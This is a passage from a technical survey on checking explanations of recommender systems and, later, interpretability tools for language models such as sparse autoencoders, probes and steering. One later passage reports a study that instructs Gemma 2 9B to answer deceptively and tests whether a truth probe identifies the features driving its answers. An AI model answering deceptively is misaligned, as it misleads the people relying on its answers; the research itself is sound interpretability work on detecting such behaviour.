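One test removed a user's history in ten steps, once starting with the items a method ranked most important and once starting with the least important. The table shows how often the target stayed in the top three for matrix factorization. For a good method, the first figure in each cell should be low and the second high.

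| Method | Amazon | MovieLens 1M | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXR | 12% / 18% | 13% / 50% | 15% / 54% |
| LIME-RS | 15% / 15% | 15% / 60% | 20% / 52% |
| SHAP | 13% / 16% | 18% / 50% | 25% / 43% |
| ACCENT | 15% / 15% | 19% / 54% | 25% / 44% |

LXR has the lowest first figure on all three datasets, which confirms the main result of its original paper. On Amazon, though, the order of removal makes little difference, and almost none for LIME-RS and ACCENT. The average Amazon user has between five and six purchases, and removing any one of them is often enough to change the list. A tenth of such a history is less than one purchase, an extreme case of the problem with percentages that Baklanov and colleagues described.

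LXR did not lead on every recommender. LIME-RS did much better on DiffRec, which generates recommendations by gradually removing noise from a user's vector. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods are not very stable across recommenders. But they made this comparison only on Amazon data, where the test is least informative, so it is worth repeating on longer histories.

In another test, each method had to name a definite set of changes that would push the target out of the top three. These are some of the results on MovieLens 1M:

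| Recommender | Method | Success rate | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | PRINCE | 14% | 10 |
| Matrix factorization | ACCENT | 18% | 1 |
| Matrix factorization | LXR | 81% | 11 |
| LightGCN | UNR-Explainer | 19% | 1 |
| LightGCN | GREASE | 19% | 33 |
| LightGCN | CF² | 55% | 62,125 |
| LightGCN | C2Explainer | 98% | 222,185 |

LXR succeeded far more often than ACCENT, but it also removed eleven films instead of one (last column), because it included every film with a weight above 0.5. The success rates therefore mean little on their own, and limiting both methods to the same number of films would make the comparison fairer. The study also put ACCENT at a disadvantage by never retraining the recommender, because ACCENT estimates the effect of retraining without an item.

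The graph methods can also change other people's interactions. C2Explainer succeeded 98% of the time, but its 222,185 changes are equivalent to more than a third of the dataset's 575,128 interactions, too many for anyone to use as an explanation. Making more changes did not always increase the success rate. On Amazon, UNR-Explainer succeeded 58% of the time with about two changes, while CF² succeeded 54% of the time with 25.

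GREASE, a method designed for graph-based recommenders, succeeded 85% of the time on Amazon but only 19% on MovieLens and 27% on Yahoo. Three of the graph methods ran out of memory on at least one of the larger datasets. On Yahoo, CF² took almost 16 minutes to explain one recommendation, while LXR, once trained, took about two milliseconds.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested explanations of an entire list, in which a single set of changes should remove as many of the top items as possible. The methods ranked in mostly the same order as for single items. The most obvious exception was CLEAR, another graph method, which came second on Amazon for single items but near the bottom for lists. SHAP also overtook LXR on one measure for Yahoo lists, but this may be a misprint, because the standard deviations suggest that two groups of SHAP's results were swapped.

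The evidence for this consistency is weaker than it looks. PRINCE and ACCENT can't produce a set of changes for a whole list, so LXR was not compared with any other method in that test for matrix factorization. C2Explainer's figures on MovieLens are identical for single items and lists, which suggests that the same changes were used for both. LXR's own success rate fell only from 81% for single items to 79% for lists of three, but its explanations grew from 11 films to 16, and to 19 for lists of five.

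## Explanations written for users

LXR's lists of 11 to 19 films may describe a recommender accurately, but few people would read one before choosing something to watch. A service usually has room for a sentence or two, and the explanation may be meant to do more than describe the model. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims an explanation can have in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*.

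| Aim | What the explanation should do | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Compare what people think the system used with what it did use |
| Scrutability | Let people tell the system it is wrong | Check whether a correction changes later recommendations |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | Ask people |
| Effectiveness | Help people make good decisions | Compare their opinion of an item before and after trying it |
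| Persuasiveness | Convince people to try or buy | Count clicks and purchases |
| Efficiency | Help people decide faster | Time them |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Ask people |

An explanation can meet one aim and fail another. Suppose a service recommends *Alien* because people with similar histories liked it. "People who watched *Halloween* also watched this" is fairly transparent, but someone who has never heard of *Alien* learns little about the film. "A slow, frightening film set on a spaceship" helps that person decide, but it doesn't explain how the system picked it. Adding "it may be too gory for you" would make the description more effective but less persuasive. Transparency can also reduce trust if people think poorly of the method once they know it.

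The aims also serve different parties. According to *Measuring “Why” in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, effectiveness serves users, persuasiveness serves providers and transparency serves the people who design the models. This view of transparency is too narrow, since a user who wants to correct a recommender also needs to know what it relied on.

### Selling an item or helping people judge it

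The best-known early experiment, reported in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000), measured persuasion. In it, 78 users of the MovieLens film site saw 21 ways of explaining a recommendation and rated how likely they would be to see the film after each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. A bar chart that grouped the ratings of people with similar tastes into good, neutral and bad scored highest, with an average of 5.25. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time came second with 5.19, although it contained no information about the film. Displays that added nothing to the recommendation averaged about 4.5.

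Participants didn't have to watch the film, so a high score means only that a display made them want to see it. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, tested whether such displays also help people judge how much they will like an item. Participants rated a book using only the explanation, with the title and author hidden, then read about the book and rated it again. If the explanation is effective, the two ratings should match.

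The chart of similar readers' ratings, the kind of explanation that had done best in the earlier comparison, led people to overrate books by about three-quarters of a star out of five. This is probably because a system recommends mostly books that similar readers liked, so the chart nearly always shows high ratings. Two other kinds of explanation caused almost no bias on average. One listed keywords from the book's description, and the other listed the user's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation.

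Opposite errors cancel in an average, so overrating one book by two stars and underrating another by two gives an average error of zero. Reading about a book is also only a substitute for reading it. Tintarev and Masthoff used the same before-and-after method in four studies of films and cameras, and in one of them people watched the films. Personalizing the explanations to mention the features each person cared about made them less effective, contrary to what the researchers expected, though it may have made people more satisfied with them. A service that chose its explanations by asking people which ones they liked could therefore end up with the less helpful kind.

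### What people report about the seven aims

In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) compared all seven aims in one experiment, using people in place of a recommender. First, 240 participants described the films they liked and disliked. Paid online workers then recommended films to them, as if to a friend about to take a flight, and wrote 7,340 explanations, each for one assigned aim. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and the original participants rated these on all seven aims, from 1 to 4. The table shows some of the average ratings from the version in which 84 participants judged one film at a time.

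| Aim given to the writer | Persuasiveness | Trust | Effectiveness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 2.86 | 2.94 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 2.64 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| Effectiveness | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.37 |
| Transparency | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 3.20 |
| None (a synopsis from a search engine) | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.76 |

Writers who tried to persuade were less persuasive than writers who tried to help people decide, and explanations written to build trust got the lowest trust score. But each row is based on only about 30 ratings, and the differences mostly disappeared when participants saw three films at once.

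The ratings for every pair of aims had at least a moderate positive correlation, although the paper's subtitle refers to the "conflicting goals" of explanations. Persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while transparency and scrutability were more distinct. This doesn't contradict Bilgic and Mooney, because Balog and Radlinski asked how helpful an explanation felt and didn't compare people's opinions of a film before and after watching it. When participants judged one film at a time, they had already seen about half of the films. If an explanation misled them about a film they hadn't seen, they couldn't know it yet, so the questionnaire could miss a conflict between persuading people and informing them.

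The synopsis contains no reason for the recommendation, yet people rated it 2.76 for helping them understand what the recommendation was based on, almost as high as the 2.83 for explanations written to persuade. High transparency ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Text learned from customer reviews

Balog and Radlinski distinguish explanations, which honestly describe how a system reached its suggestion, from justifications, which give plausible reasons for liking the item. Most systems that generate text for users produce justifications, largely because of the available training data.

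Early systems filled in templates, such as "You might like this phone because of its ___". According to Sani and colleagues, templates stayed close to the model's logic but could express little. Researchers who wanted more natural text turned to neural networks, which need many training examples. Nobody had a large collection of true reasons for recommendations, but shopping and travel sites had millions of reviews, each linked to a customer, an item and a rating. So the usual training task became predicting a customer's rating of an item and writing the review to go with it.

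Customers write reviews after trying a product, so a review can't contain the recommender's reason for suggesting it. A comment like "The strap broke within a week" was not available to the system when it recommended the watch. A network trained on reviews learns to guess what the customer will say later. Sani and colleagues note that the tone of the generated text sometimes doesn't even match the predicted rating.

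Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested whether generated explanations at least agree with what the customer wrote. They did this in three steps:

1. A language model split each Amazon review into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and dropped remarks that didn't concern the product.
2. A fixed rule joined the statements into a reference text of the form "The user would appreciate this product because… However, they may dislike that…".
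3. Six explanation models wrote their own texts, and another language model checked these against the reference.

Precision is the share of generated statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the generated text covers. The ranges cover five product categories.

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | Recurrent network | 4–21% | 0–10% |
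| Att2Seq | Recurrent network | 23–28% | 19–24% |
| CER | Transformer | 19–26% | 12–17% |
| PETER | Transformer | 18–24% | 12–15% |
| PEPLER | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 16–26% | 12–21% |
| XRec | Large language model | 23–33% | 19–30% |

The models' precision ranged from 4.4% to 32.9%. On BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity between texts, the same models scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "the battery lasts all day" and "the battery barely lasts the morning" get a high score. The reference texts also share connecting phrases, so a model can raise its score just by reproducing them.

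Precision here is the share of generated statements that match the customer's review, so some of the two-thirds or more that don't match may still be true. For example, a generated text may correctly say that a sweater runs true to size when the reviewer didn't mention it. Two real customers often mention different things, and the study doesn't report how well one customer's review would score against another's. Without that comparison, we can't tell how far 33% is from the best achievable result.

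A second set of measures, which compares pairs of statements, also gave low scores but ranked the models differently. For sports products, XRec had the highest precision in the table's measure and the lowest in this one. The second measure detects contradictions too, and in four of the five categories XRec's statements contradicted the references more than they supported them. So some of the errors can't be explained by the reviewer leaving something out.

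*Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) avoids invented claims by choosing statements from existing reviews. In ranking statements about one product for a particular user, putting the most common statements first beat the leading personalized models on average. This suggests that models have learned little about which facts matter to which users.

### Tying the text to the model

Sani and colleagues' own system, FIRE, uses a recommender with named inputs. A language model extracts customers' needs and products' features from reviews, and a set of decision trees uses these to predict whether a customer will like a product. SHAP then finds the inputs that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model turns them into a sentence, for example that a guest will enjoy a hotel because it has a gym and exercise is important to them.

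This reflects how the model produces its scores much more closely than an imitated review does, but it explains FIRE's decision trees, not whatever recommender a service already has. The word "because" can also go beyond the evidence by implying that the match between the gym and the guest's interest in exercise mattered. SHAP may show that each raised the score, but perhaps the model scores hotels with gyms higher for all guests, and scores all hotels higher for guests who exercise.

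*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* starts from a set of films whose removal from a user's history pushes the top recommendation out of the top five. These sets averaged between 10 and 21 films, depending on the search method. A language model receives the years and genres of up to 20 of them, along with a sample of the user's other films, and writes a short summary. One summary was "(Because you watched) comedy and drama films from 1990s".

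That summary fitted 53% of the removed films but also about 45% of the films that stayed, so it hardly distinguishes the films that mattered from the rest. The best combination of methods achieved an average difference of only 22 percentage points, although between 59% and 91% of summaries passed a check of their language. A simple further test would be to remove every film that fits the summary from the user's history and see whether the recommendation disappears more often than after removing the same number of random films.

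### Profiles that people can edit

A written profile seems to solve the fidelity problem, because the text that people read is also the model's input. In User Profile Recommendation (UPR), a 2024 method, one language model summarizes a person's reviews as a short profile. A second model predicts the person's rating of a film from the profile and the film's title. A user who disagrees with the profile can rewrite it, which should change the recommendations.

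In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) reproduced the method's main accuracy results and then tested the profile edits. They began with a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies. One edit added action scenes and thrillers, and another replaced the whole profile with a taste for crime and mystery. For each version, the model rated 110 films each from romance, action and crime, this time using their descriptions as well as their titles.

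| Films | Original average | Change after adding action | Change after switching to crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | +0.186 | +0.059 |
| Action | 4.008 | +0.195 | +0.066 |
| Crime | 3.999 | +0.204 | +0.086 |

Both edits raised the ratings of all three genres by nearly the same amount, and the differences between genres were not statistically significant. After the switch to crime, romance films still had the highest average. Crime films moved up about four places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

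To find out why, Mamie and van den Bergh had the model rate 24 items for 25 real profiles and divided the variation in the ratings into three parts. With descriptions, 48.5% came from the profile alone, 35.5% from the item alone, and 16.1% from the combination of the two. With titles only, the combination accounted for 4.1%. Only the combination can represent a taste for crime films. The profile part raises or lowers all of a person's ratings together, like Joe's habit of rating films 0.3 below average in the *Titanic* example, so it can't change the order of that person's ratings.

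On a map of the model's activations, the profiles formed clear groups that reflected how they were worded. The groups had almost no relation to the genres that 1,500 users had reviewed. A probe for each user's main genre was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing "romance" would have been right 53.0% of the time. The map would have been misleading because the groups looked like types of viewer and each edit moved the profile smoothly across it.

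The researchers also steered the model directly. They took the difference between its average activations for crime and romance profiles and added it to the activations at the profile's words, in an early, a middle and a late layer. At full strength, this raised a probe's estimate that the user preferred crime from 6% to 100%. That rise was partly inevitable, because the probe detects the same difference that the researchers added. The recommendations were the real test, and they hardly changed. The average rating of crime films fell from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank changed by at most 0.2 places.

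The model may have had little personalization to steer. For each of 200 users, Mamie and van den Bergh took one film the user had chosen and ranked it among 99 the user had never rated. On average, a factorization trained to rank films placed the chosen film above 81% of the others, and a plain popularity list placed it above 70%. UPR placed it above 54% when using titles and 51% when using descriptions, where chance is 50%. The original accuracy test could not show this because it only measured how well the model ordered films that a user had already chosen.

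They blame the training objective. UPR learns to predict ratings of films that people chose to watch, so its training data leaves out the films they would not have picked. Ordinary factorization trained on ratings did just as badly (55%), which supports this explanation. They have not confirmed it, though, because they did not retrain UPR to rank films. Although the edits came from a single handwritten profile, these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that users can steer predictions towards their real tastes. The profile was readable and the model did use it, but mostly to estimate how generously the person rated films.

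Other designs respond better. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added requests to written profiles for more or less of a genre, or of content such as a dog dying. They then measured the chance that a film with that genre or content ranked above one without it. When a language model scored each film, requests for more raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points and requests for less lowered it by 2.7. A second method ranked films by how similar their descriptions were to the profile. With this method, requests for more raised the chance by 6.4 points, but requests for less also raised it, by 4.7 points, presumably because a profile that mentions mystery films resembles descriptions of mystery films even if it says the user doesn't want them.

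Anyone who checks only the profile will miss these failures. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports that more than 98% of its automatic edits left the rest of a shopper's profile intact. This is a useful check on the text, but it doesn't test what the system then recommends.

The largest example is CLEAR, which Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. It infers a list of each person's interests, links each interest to actions in their history, and lets them add or suppress entries (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, *CLEAR*, 2026). In a test, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. This shows that the list describes people well, but not that it explains why the recommender chose a particular video. Guo and colleagues also say that the list doesn't expose everything the recommender has learned.

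A separate randomized experiment tested the effect of edits by removing parts of the system one after another. It measured the share of newly added interests for which people got at least one matching video the same day. Removing the extra ranking weight for new interests lowered that share by 8.7 percentage points, removing reserved places at the top lowered it by 11.1, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by 13.7. Removing the parts in a different order could give different figures. The edits work because Meta built systems to act on them, which an editable text box alone does not provide.

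### When a plausible explanation is enough

There is a reasonable case for explanations that ignore the model, because a person choosing a film mostly needs to know what it is like. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide even if collaborative filtering chose the film without any information about genres. In Balog and Radlinski's study, synopses did about as well as the best explanations on every aim except transparency.

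This defence holds if the explanation is true of the item and helps people predict what they will think of it. It doesn't cover a fluent text that invents a product's qualities, or a chart that makes every book look good. Counting clicks isn't enough to test an explanation, because it favours explanations that sell the item. The service should also ask people afterwards whether the item was what they expected.

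The defence doesn't apply when the text makes a claim about the system. If *Halloween* had no effect on the recommendations, a user who believes "because you watched *Halloween*" may delete the film from their history and get the same recommendations. This matters more for job advertisements, where applicants can't learn from a pleasant description of the vacancy whether the system used a direction that correlates with gender. A service that hasn't tested its reasons could leave out the "because" and put the same description under the heading "About this film".

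## The same checks applied to language models

Researchers can test a language model, like a recommender, by comparing a feature with a random direction, training the model twice or deleting the supposed cause of an output. In 2025 and 2026, they ran such checks mostly on open language models with up to about nine billion parameters, such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. Many claims turned out weaker than they had seemed, though not always for the same reason as in recommenders.

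### SAEs with random parts

On the synthetic shoppers, a partly frozen SAE did about as well as an ordinary one only when the embeddings were very small. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger version of this test on language models. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma 2 2B, which are vectors of 2,304 numbers, and built three versions with random parts:

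- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which texts activate a feature are random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

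The table shows results for one type of SAE with an average of 160 active features. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five features that best match a concept; guessing would score 0.50. Editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

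| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model label 200 features and predict from each label which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the soft-frozen decoder.

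Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline does so on every score. The soft-frozen decoder ties with the trained SAE on editing and labelling but falls well behind on probing with five features, while the frozen decoder does better on probing and worse on editing. In their own tests across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

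The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because training can turn each feature a long way towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions can't move at all, the editing score drops to 0.55. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone.

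The probing result is more damaging to SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Klenitskiy and colleagues chose the best of 2,048 features for each genre, which has the same weakness. The tie on editing probably has a different cause, which is how much the soft-frozen decoder can still learn. The result on the synthetic shoppers probably came from small vectors, but neither of these results does.

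### Features known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43%.

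Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. In this design, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reproduce much of the data without learning the rest. The same thing happens in recommenders, because a squared-error objective rewards accuracy on whatever occurs often, such as a common word in text or a frequently rated film like *Miss Congeniality*.

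When every direction was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200. This doesn't settle which SAE to use, because on Gemma's real activations, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again came close to the fully trained one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, explain mathematically why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. They analyse a simplified SAE that has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. One of their examples has three directions at equal angles in two dimensions, as in the earlier horror, musicals and westerns example. If a user's true weights are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the optimal SAE in their theory gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three tastes are lost.

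The SAE causes only part of the problem. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector, so no method could tell these two users apart. A search for the sparsest exact description would still find 0.4 for horror and 0.2 for musicals. The SAE misses the musicals because its encoder calculates each activation in a single step, and in this example the horror component exactly cancels the one for musicals. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a similar result on toy data. In those tests, sparse coding, which searches for the best description of each input separately, recovered hidden variables that SAEs missed.

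Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only for extremely sparse data, in which almost every input contains at most one true feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a more optimistic result, that data can determine the features if each input contains a limited number of them, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and certain other conditions hold. Nobody knows how closely a real language model meets either set of conditions.

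Labels help detect features when the true features are known. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes trained with labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAE reached about 0.88. The activations contained the information, but the SAE didn't isolate it as cleanly as the probes did.

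This is the same failure as on the synthetic shoppers, and it probably has the same cause: the true features aren't always the most compact way to reconstruct the data.

### Training again with another seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, changing the seed should have little effect on which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed.

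They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Vectors with hundreds of numbers practically never match that closely by chance.

On the small model Pythia 160M, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

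Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a second run would find the same feature. Averaging scores over several seeds, as Dervishaj and colleagues did for disentanglement, wouldn't show whether the runs found the same features, because two runs can get the same score with different features.

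The figures also depend on how the SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older ReLU design. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 features active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also found that statistics from a single run, such as how crowded the directions around a feature are, predict fairly well whether the feature is stable. Researchers who can do only one training run could use these statistics to decide which features to distrust.

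In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study what the unstable features do. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features nearly always came back and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable group mostly tracked rare surface patterns, such as particular letter sequences.

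Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature they removed. Removing the stable features still worsened reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time.

This closely resembles the rotation problem in matrix factorization, but the cause is only partly the same. Rotated factorizations are equally good, whereas an SAE's sparsity constraint favours some directions over others. Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and longer training did increase the overlap. For some features, though, the ambiguity may be as complete as in matrix factorization. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in which a group of true features was confined to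 a few dimensions. SAEs recovered the subspace containing those features, but never the individual features.

### Simpler ways to detect and steer

An SAE could miss many true features and still be useful, so researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding probes built on SAE features to a set of ordinary probes improves results on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, once choosing from the ordinary probes alone and once with the SAE probes included.

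With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, but found no consistent gain in those cases either. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

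In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, they report AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score also runs from 0 to 2, and it is zero if any of the three scores is zero.

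| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between group means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples instead of by its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the gap therefore came from inaccurate feature labels, as with the "action" feature in Arviv and colleagues' recommender. The test was also easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

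The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between detection and steering with their genre probes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show how useful better labels can be for steering. They matched SAE features to the tags that Stack Exchange users put on their posts, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum that also passed a rough test of influence on the output. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests, though less well than prompting.

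This comparison favours the SAE. Its features were the best matches from a large pool, while Wu and colleagues' methods had to handle whatever concepts they were given. The LoRA score also comes from the older concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen re-ran prompting with the new labels, its score rose too, which suggests the new concepts were easier and LoRA might also have improved. Even so, the result makes it hard to blame the original failure on the features alone.

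SAEs look most useful when there are no labelled examples of the thing to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) studies how to detect unsafe text using only examples of safe text. An ordinary probe can't be trained this way because it needs examples of both. For one existing detection method, switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters.

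The pattern and its explanation are the same as in recommenders. Labelled examples contain information about the concept that an SAE never receives. However, prompting's large lead is specific to language models that have learned to follow written instructions. The nearest equivalent in a recommender is editing a written profile, which had little effect in Mamie and van den Bergh's tests.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

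A probe can succeed without revealing much about the model. If a probe is trained to detect nouns and the same words occur in its training and test data, it may just memorise which words are nouns. A control task measures this by giving each word a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be 1 and "river" always 0, which the probe can learn only by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers introduced these tasks to measure a probe's selectivity, which is how much better it does on the real labels than on the random ones. Göpfert and colleagues' tag for odd release years served a similar purpose for films, but memorisation is a greater danger in text because the same words recur.

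In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control task to test small neural probes trained to read the answers to simple questions from activations before the model had produced them. For the colours of objects, the right answer was among a probe's top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. But a list of ten common colours covers most objects, whatever the activations contain. The control task revealed this problem, and Nadaf rejected six apparent successes. As with the purity of Arviv and colleagues' drama feature, the score meant little unless one knew how common the answers were.

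Passing a control task shows only that the information is present in the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a great deal of such information, and that researchers still need to consider carefully what its presence proves. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its internal activations.

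Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truth. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". The experiment had three steps:

1. They used an SAE with 16,384 features to split up the activations just before the answer. They ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's.
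2. They made a second ranking by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature.
3. They removed groups of features by subtracting each one's contribution from the activation, and counted how many answers flipped.

The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though that is more than the roughly two expected by chance. As a check, the researchers also ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The last column of the table shows the results.

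| Features removed | Answers flipped | Answers flipped, separate statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 | 12% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 9% |
| Random | 1% | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from general damage. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did. Someone who watched only the probe would have concluded that the wrong group mattered more.

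The researchers chose the shared features for their likely effect on the answer, so the gap between the groups was partly expected. It also shrank on separate statements. The probe's ranking didn't account for how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 13% for 16 shared features. So the probe did depend on features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone didn't show which ones.

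*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two families of models, the internal pathways that encode a concept and those that generate the output did not overlap in their effects.

Removing a probe's direction can also mislead because, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out, other directions may carry the same information. The paper recommends training a new probe on the altered activations to check whether the concept is gone. The same redundancy probably affected Klenitskiy and colleagues' ablation of a science fiction feature.

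In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a small model did worse than chance on a two-way choice, and a direction in its activations distinguished repeated cases from non-repeated ones. Subtracting that direction once lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. If the direction had caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy.

Nadaf also found the opposite mismatch. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a direction produced the right answers even though applying the model's own output layer to earlier layers never revealed them. More flexible probes recovered the answers in five of the ten. This resembles Bal's features that steered without responding, but the mechanism seems different. Nadaf argues that these directions determine what later layers calculate and don't contain the answer.

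A language model is more likely than a matrix factorization model to contain information it doesn't use. In matrix factorization, anything a probe can read from a film's vector will normally affect some user's predicted score. But a probe can read a direction in a language model, or in a transformer recommender such as SASRec, that has no effect on the later layers.

### Reasons a model gives in words

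Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning reads like an explanation, and we can test it much as we test "because you watched *Halloween*", by removing the supposed cause and running the model again.

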